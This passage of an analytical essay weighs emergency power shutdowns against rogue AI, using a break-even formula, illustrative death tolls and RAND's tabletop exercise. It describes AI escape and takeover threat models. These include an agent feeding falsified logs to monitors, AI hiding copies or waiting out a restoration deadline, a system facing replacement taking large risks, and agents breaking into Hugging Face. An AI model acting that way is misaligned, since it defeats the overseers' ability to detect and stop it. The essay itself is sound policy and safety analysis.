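Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental incidents, in which AI systems might react to one another faster than people can follow. Breaking the connection between the systems ends the problem, so operators could reset the breakers quickly. Against an adversarial AI, he wants someone with the proper authority to decide on each step deliberately, and he wants each step to remain in force until investigators have confirmed that the threat is gone.

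Officials who mistook an accident for an attack might keep the power off while they searched for an enemy that didn't exist, and officials who made the opposite mistake might reset the system and release the AI. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that telling the two apart matters a great deal, but he leaves detection and verification outside his framework. He also describes accidents that would look like attacks because many AI systems coordinate without any intent.

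The step from Class 0 to Class 1 is very large. He thinks officials would rarely need to shut down just two or three data centres, because an AI that had spread beyond one would probably be in many. That seems doubtful, since companies often run one model in several buildings, and officials could shut down all of those while leaving other companies' data centres running.

Gruetzemacher defines each class by the response it merits, so officials cannot use the classes to judge how severe an incident is. They have to judge that by comparing harms. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI research, expects AI to cause a disaster soon that people could recover from, perhaps a temporary failure of power or financial systems, according to NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*. Cutting a country's power to prevent a temporary blackout would not be justified, because it would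 cause the same harm.

Gruetzemacher is not entirely clear whether officials should count the harm an AI has already done or the harm it threatens to do. For a worldwide power cut, it makes sense to count only the threatened harm. If officials waited until the AI had killed as many people as a blackout would kill, the shutdown would come too late to prevent those deaths.

He supports wide power cuts only when people are about to lose control of their future. Such cuts could deprive billions of people of medical care, food and water, so he wants approval from the highest political authority and extremely high confidence that the threat is real. He usually rules out automatic triggers because a false alarm would be so destructive.

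But he concedes that investigators may not become that confident quickly, which is one reason he treats a power cut as a last resort. He also suggests that the people who control the infrastructure might need standing instructions to shut it down if nobody can contact them. This would guard against an AI that had cut communications, but an ordinary communications failure, or one caused by a hostile state, could then set off a blackout.

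### The break-even calculation

Counting only deaths, a shutdown is worth its cost if

*P* × *r* × *H* > *D*

A shutdown is expected to prevent more deaths than it causes if *P* × *r* × *H* > *D*, where *P* is the probability that the threat is real and catastrophic, *r* is the share of that risk the shutdown removes, *H* is the number of deaths threatened and *D* is the number the shutdown causes. Gruetzemacher's comparison amounts to *H* > *D*, which is equivalent only if the threat is certain and the shutdown is sure to work. If *P* is 50 per cent and *r* is 10 per cent, *H* has to be more than 20 times *D*.

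All the numbers below are illustrative. The targeted cut disconnects one data centre running an AI that might kill 10,000 people, for example by disabling hospitals. The worldwide cut is a response to an AI that might kill all 8 billion people.

| Shutdown | *P* | *r* | Expected deaths prevented | *D* | Worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 10% | 80% | 800 | 5 | Yes |
| Targeted, alarm probably false | 1% | 80% | 80 | 5 | Yes |
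| Targeted, most copies elsewhere | 10% | 1% | 10 | 5 | Yes, narrowly |
| Worldwide, one month | 10% | 10% | 80 million | 10 million | Yes |
| Worldwide, one month, alarm probably false | 1% | 10% | 8 million | 10 million | No |
| Worldwide, one month, most copies survive | 10% | 1% | 8 million | 10 million | No |
| Worldwide, one year | 10% | 10% | 80 million | 1 billion | No |

The targeted cut is justified even if 99 in 100 alarms are false, because each mistaken cut does so little harm. The month-long worldwide cut is justified if *P* and *r* are both 10 per cent, but not if either falls to 1 per cent. A low *r* is likely, since data centres have backup power, some countries might refuse to take part, and the AI might have hidden copies.

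Even if the threat is certain, with *P* at 100 per cent, a shutdown is worthwhile only if *r* exceeds *D* ÷ *H*. A year-long shutdown that killed an eighth of humanity would have to remove more than an eighth of the risk of extinction. If a year without power killed 90 per cent of people, as some American politicians have claimed, the shutdown would have to remove more than 90 per cent of the risk.

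The month-long worldwide cut passes the test by a wide margin, even though it has only a 1 in 100 chance (*P* × *r*) of preventing the catastrophe and would kill 10 million people whether or not it worked. Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths should accept that, but many people would not. A government that did would be easy to manipulate, since anyone who could fake enough evidence to raise its estimate of *P* to 10 per cent could provoke a worldwide blackout.

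Uncertainty about the death toll is another, more practical reason for caution. The evidence on hunger suggests that a long outage could kill anywhere from several million to several billion people. Even for a month-long outage, raising *D* from 10 million to 100 million would reverse the answer. Gruetzemacher's demand for high confidence is stricter than the arithmetic requires, but it gives some protection against errors in the other numbers.

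Officials should also judge a wider shutdown by the extra risk it removes. Suppose an AI that threatens everyone is running mostly in one data centre, *P* is 10 per cent, and a targeted cut removes 80 per cent of the risk. Adding a month-long worldwide cut raises this to 81 per cent. The targeted cut prevents 640 million expected deaths, while the worldwide cut prevents another 8 million but causes about 10 million. Judging the two cuts together would hide this net loss, because combined they prevent 648 million expected deaths and cause about 10 million.

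The formula leaves out the possibility that an AI takes power from people without killing them, which is part of what Gruetzemacher wants to prevent. It also leaves out future generations, and counting them would make extinction a far greater loss. Including either would strengthen the case for a shutdown, unless the shutdown made matters worse. If a shutdown disabled the people fighting the AI and their tools more than the AI itself, *r* would be negative, and no value of *P* or *H* could make the shutdown worthwhile.

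### How long it takes to be sure

Investigating before acting reduces the risk of a needless shutdown but gives the AI more time to spread. In the earlier example of a month-long worldwide cut, with *r* at 10 per cent but *P* at only 2 per cent, acting at once would prevent 16 million expected deaths and cause 10 million, a net saving of 6 million lives.

Suppose that a week's investigation could settle the question, but *r* fell to 5 per cent in the meantime. Officials would then cut the power only if the threat was real, which has a 2 per cent chance. In expectation, they would prevent 8 million deaths and cause 200,000, so waiting would be slightly better than acting at once. If *r* fell below about 4 per cent, acting at once would be better. This calculation ignores anyone the AI killed during the week, and no real investigation would be so conclusive.

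The AI might also interfere with the investigation. In the data centre scenario that Colgan and colleagues describe, the company's monitoring detects nothing because the agent supplies falsified logs. A second check that relied on the same logs would add little confidence.

RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise gives some idea of how officials might act while still unsure. Smith and colleagues published the results of four runs in October 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played senior members of the US National Security Council. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

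The game began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and similar attacks were reported abroad. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. By then the agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and had not communicated with anyone.

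The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted a forceful response that would deter it from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They could hardly prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time, so they wanted faster ways to trace an attack.

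Meanwhile, they chose measures that would be useful whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of essential and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In the calculation, these measures have a small *D*, so a mistake about *P* matters less.

All four groups asked whether the United States could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale, and wanted the means to shut down only the most dangerous ones. They thought the government was poorly equipped to do this and would need help from the companies that made and ran the machines. They did not know how much their emergency measures would harm the public. Their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

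The exercise is weak evidence of what a government would do. The sessions were short, most players were analysts, and the organisers changed the scenario slightly between runs. They also chose a scenario in which the AI spread worldwide, which partly explains the players' doubts about stopping it. Vermeer, who separately concluded that global measures were unreliable, helped write the report on the exercise, so the two findings are not fully independent.

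The difficulty of tracing an attack was realistic, however. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). But officials who wanted to cut the attacker's power would have needed to know where it was running.

### When to restore the power

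If the power returns before searchers have found and deleted the AI, most of the benefit is lost, even though people have died in the blackout. *D* also grows with time, probably faster each week as fuel, medicine and food run out.

Officials would therefore have to keep asking whether another week without power was worth the further deaths. Deaths that had already happened should not affect the answer, because restoring the power would not undo them. Suppose that after a month there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI capable of killing everyone still exists, and that another week without power would kill 5 million people. The extra week is worth it only if it removes more than 0.125 per cent of the remaining risk. Nobody could measure a difference that small, so officials would have to rely on judgement. Copies of the AI might also survive any search and start again later.

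Searching without electricity would be slow, because investigators cannot scan a switched-off computer remotely and need power to examine it on site. Gruetzemacher suggests giving data centres a special "safe mode", in which computers could start up for inspection without returning to normal work. He also notes that officials could disable the networks before turning the power back on. They could then restore electricity to waterworks and hospitals first and continue the search with far fewer deaths. This would work only if the AI needed the network, and services that rely on the internet would still be down.

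The law offers little guidance on ending a shutdown. Perez, a law professor, surveyed 40 laws and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained when it could start again.

He describes one recent shutdown that ended in an orderly way. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, citing a known method of bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. After training software to block that method, it restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. Anthropic could test whether it had fixed a specific fault, but no comparable test could rule out hidden copies of an AI somewhere in the world.

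A government could set a deadline for restoring power before the shutdown began. This would help households and farmers plan, and prevent officials from extending a deadly blackout week by week in the hope of finding one more copy of the AI. But an AI that learned of the deadline could wait until the power came back.

### Preparation, prevention and futility

Gruetzemacher argues that preparing society for a blackout would make it safer from AI. If leaders knew that food, medicine and essential power would remain available, they would be more willing to order a shutdown when they needed one. This would make the threat of a shutdown more credible, which might deter an AI from attempting a takeover. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience to slowing AI development, though their strategy includes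 countering hostile states that use AI for military purposes.

In the month-long example, if preparation lowered *D* from 10 million to 1 million, the lowest *P* that would justify a shutdown would fall from 1.25 per cent to 0.125 per cent. That would save many lives if a shutdown was going to happen anyway. But it would make governments more willing to act on weak evidence, and if they ordered more than ten times as many shutdowns, shutdowns would kill more people in total. Some preparations would also help the AI. A hospital's generator can run a server, so more backup power would make it harder to cut off the AI's electricity.

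Deterrence is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes that the AI weighs its chances and would rather wait than fail. Gruetzemacher himself suggests that a system about to be replaced might take large risks. Another system might hide more carefully or take control of the power supply first. The case for preparation is stronger without deterrence, because stored food and medicine would save lives in a blackout from any cause.

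Better defences for infrastructure might also prevent an AI from doing harm. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses RAND's hope that practical safeguards could protect infrastructure even from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Such safeguards would also work against a superintelligence that obeyed a hostile state or a criminal. Nobody has tested them against a superintelligence, but unlike preparations for a blackout, they could reduce *P* as well as *D*.

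Vermeer puts prevention first because he found no reliable way to stop an AI that had already spread around the world. A hypothetical calculation supports this priority. Suppose prevention has a 1 per cent chance of failing and a late shutdown would remove a tenth of the resulting risk. Having the shutdown available would lower the overall risk by 0.1 percentage points, while halving the chance that prevention fails would lower it by 0.5. Prevention also avoids the deaths a blackout would cause.

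Planning for a shutdown still makes sense because prevention can fail. Perez expects failures in systems as complex as AI agents, and argues that governments need the power to stop these systems however fast development goes. He examined 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that in about 80 per cent nobody stopped the system. Two language models classified the incidents, so some classifications may be wrong. The sample also leaves out most cases where somebody stopped a system before it did harm, so the true share of successful stops is probably higher. Even so, it is reasonable to prepare for people failing to act as well as acting needlessly.

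Sceptics argue that planning would be futile because a capable enough AI could evade any shutdown. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Fox News that some AI systems could run on computers outside American jurisdiction, or entirely on their own, so kill switches would help "to some extent, but not completely", NDTV reported. When the British government rejected a proposed kill-switch law, it similarly said that Britain could not simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*. Axios reported in September 2026 that researchers did not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

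These are good reasons to expect a low *r* once an AI has spread, but not every rogue AI will have spread. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists three conditions under which switching a system off can work: people identify the danger in time, they can reach its components, and stopping them doesn't create a greater hazard. The case of the agents that broke into Hugging Face came close to meeting all three. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* explains that the agents' weights never left OpenAI's computers, so someone could have unplugged the right machines.

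Even a very capable AI might be vulnerable just after it escapes control. Gruetzemacher describes a short period when such a system still depends on computers that people can identify, because it has not yet set up copies elsewhere. A targeted cut could work then if officials acted quickly. In the illustrative table, such a cut was still worth making when it removed only 1 per cent of the risk, so the possibility of failure is a poor reason not to try.

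The futility argument is much stronger against a worldwide power cut, which would kill so many people that it might not be justified if *r* was low. Officials can cut power locally if the AI is still in a few known places, while a worldwide cut may achieve too little if the AI has hidden copies in many countries. A worldwide cut could make sense only if the AI had spread too far for officials to target but not far enough to survive, and they would have to recognise that situation while it lasted.
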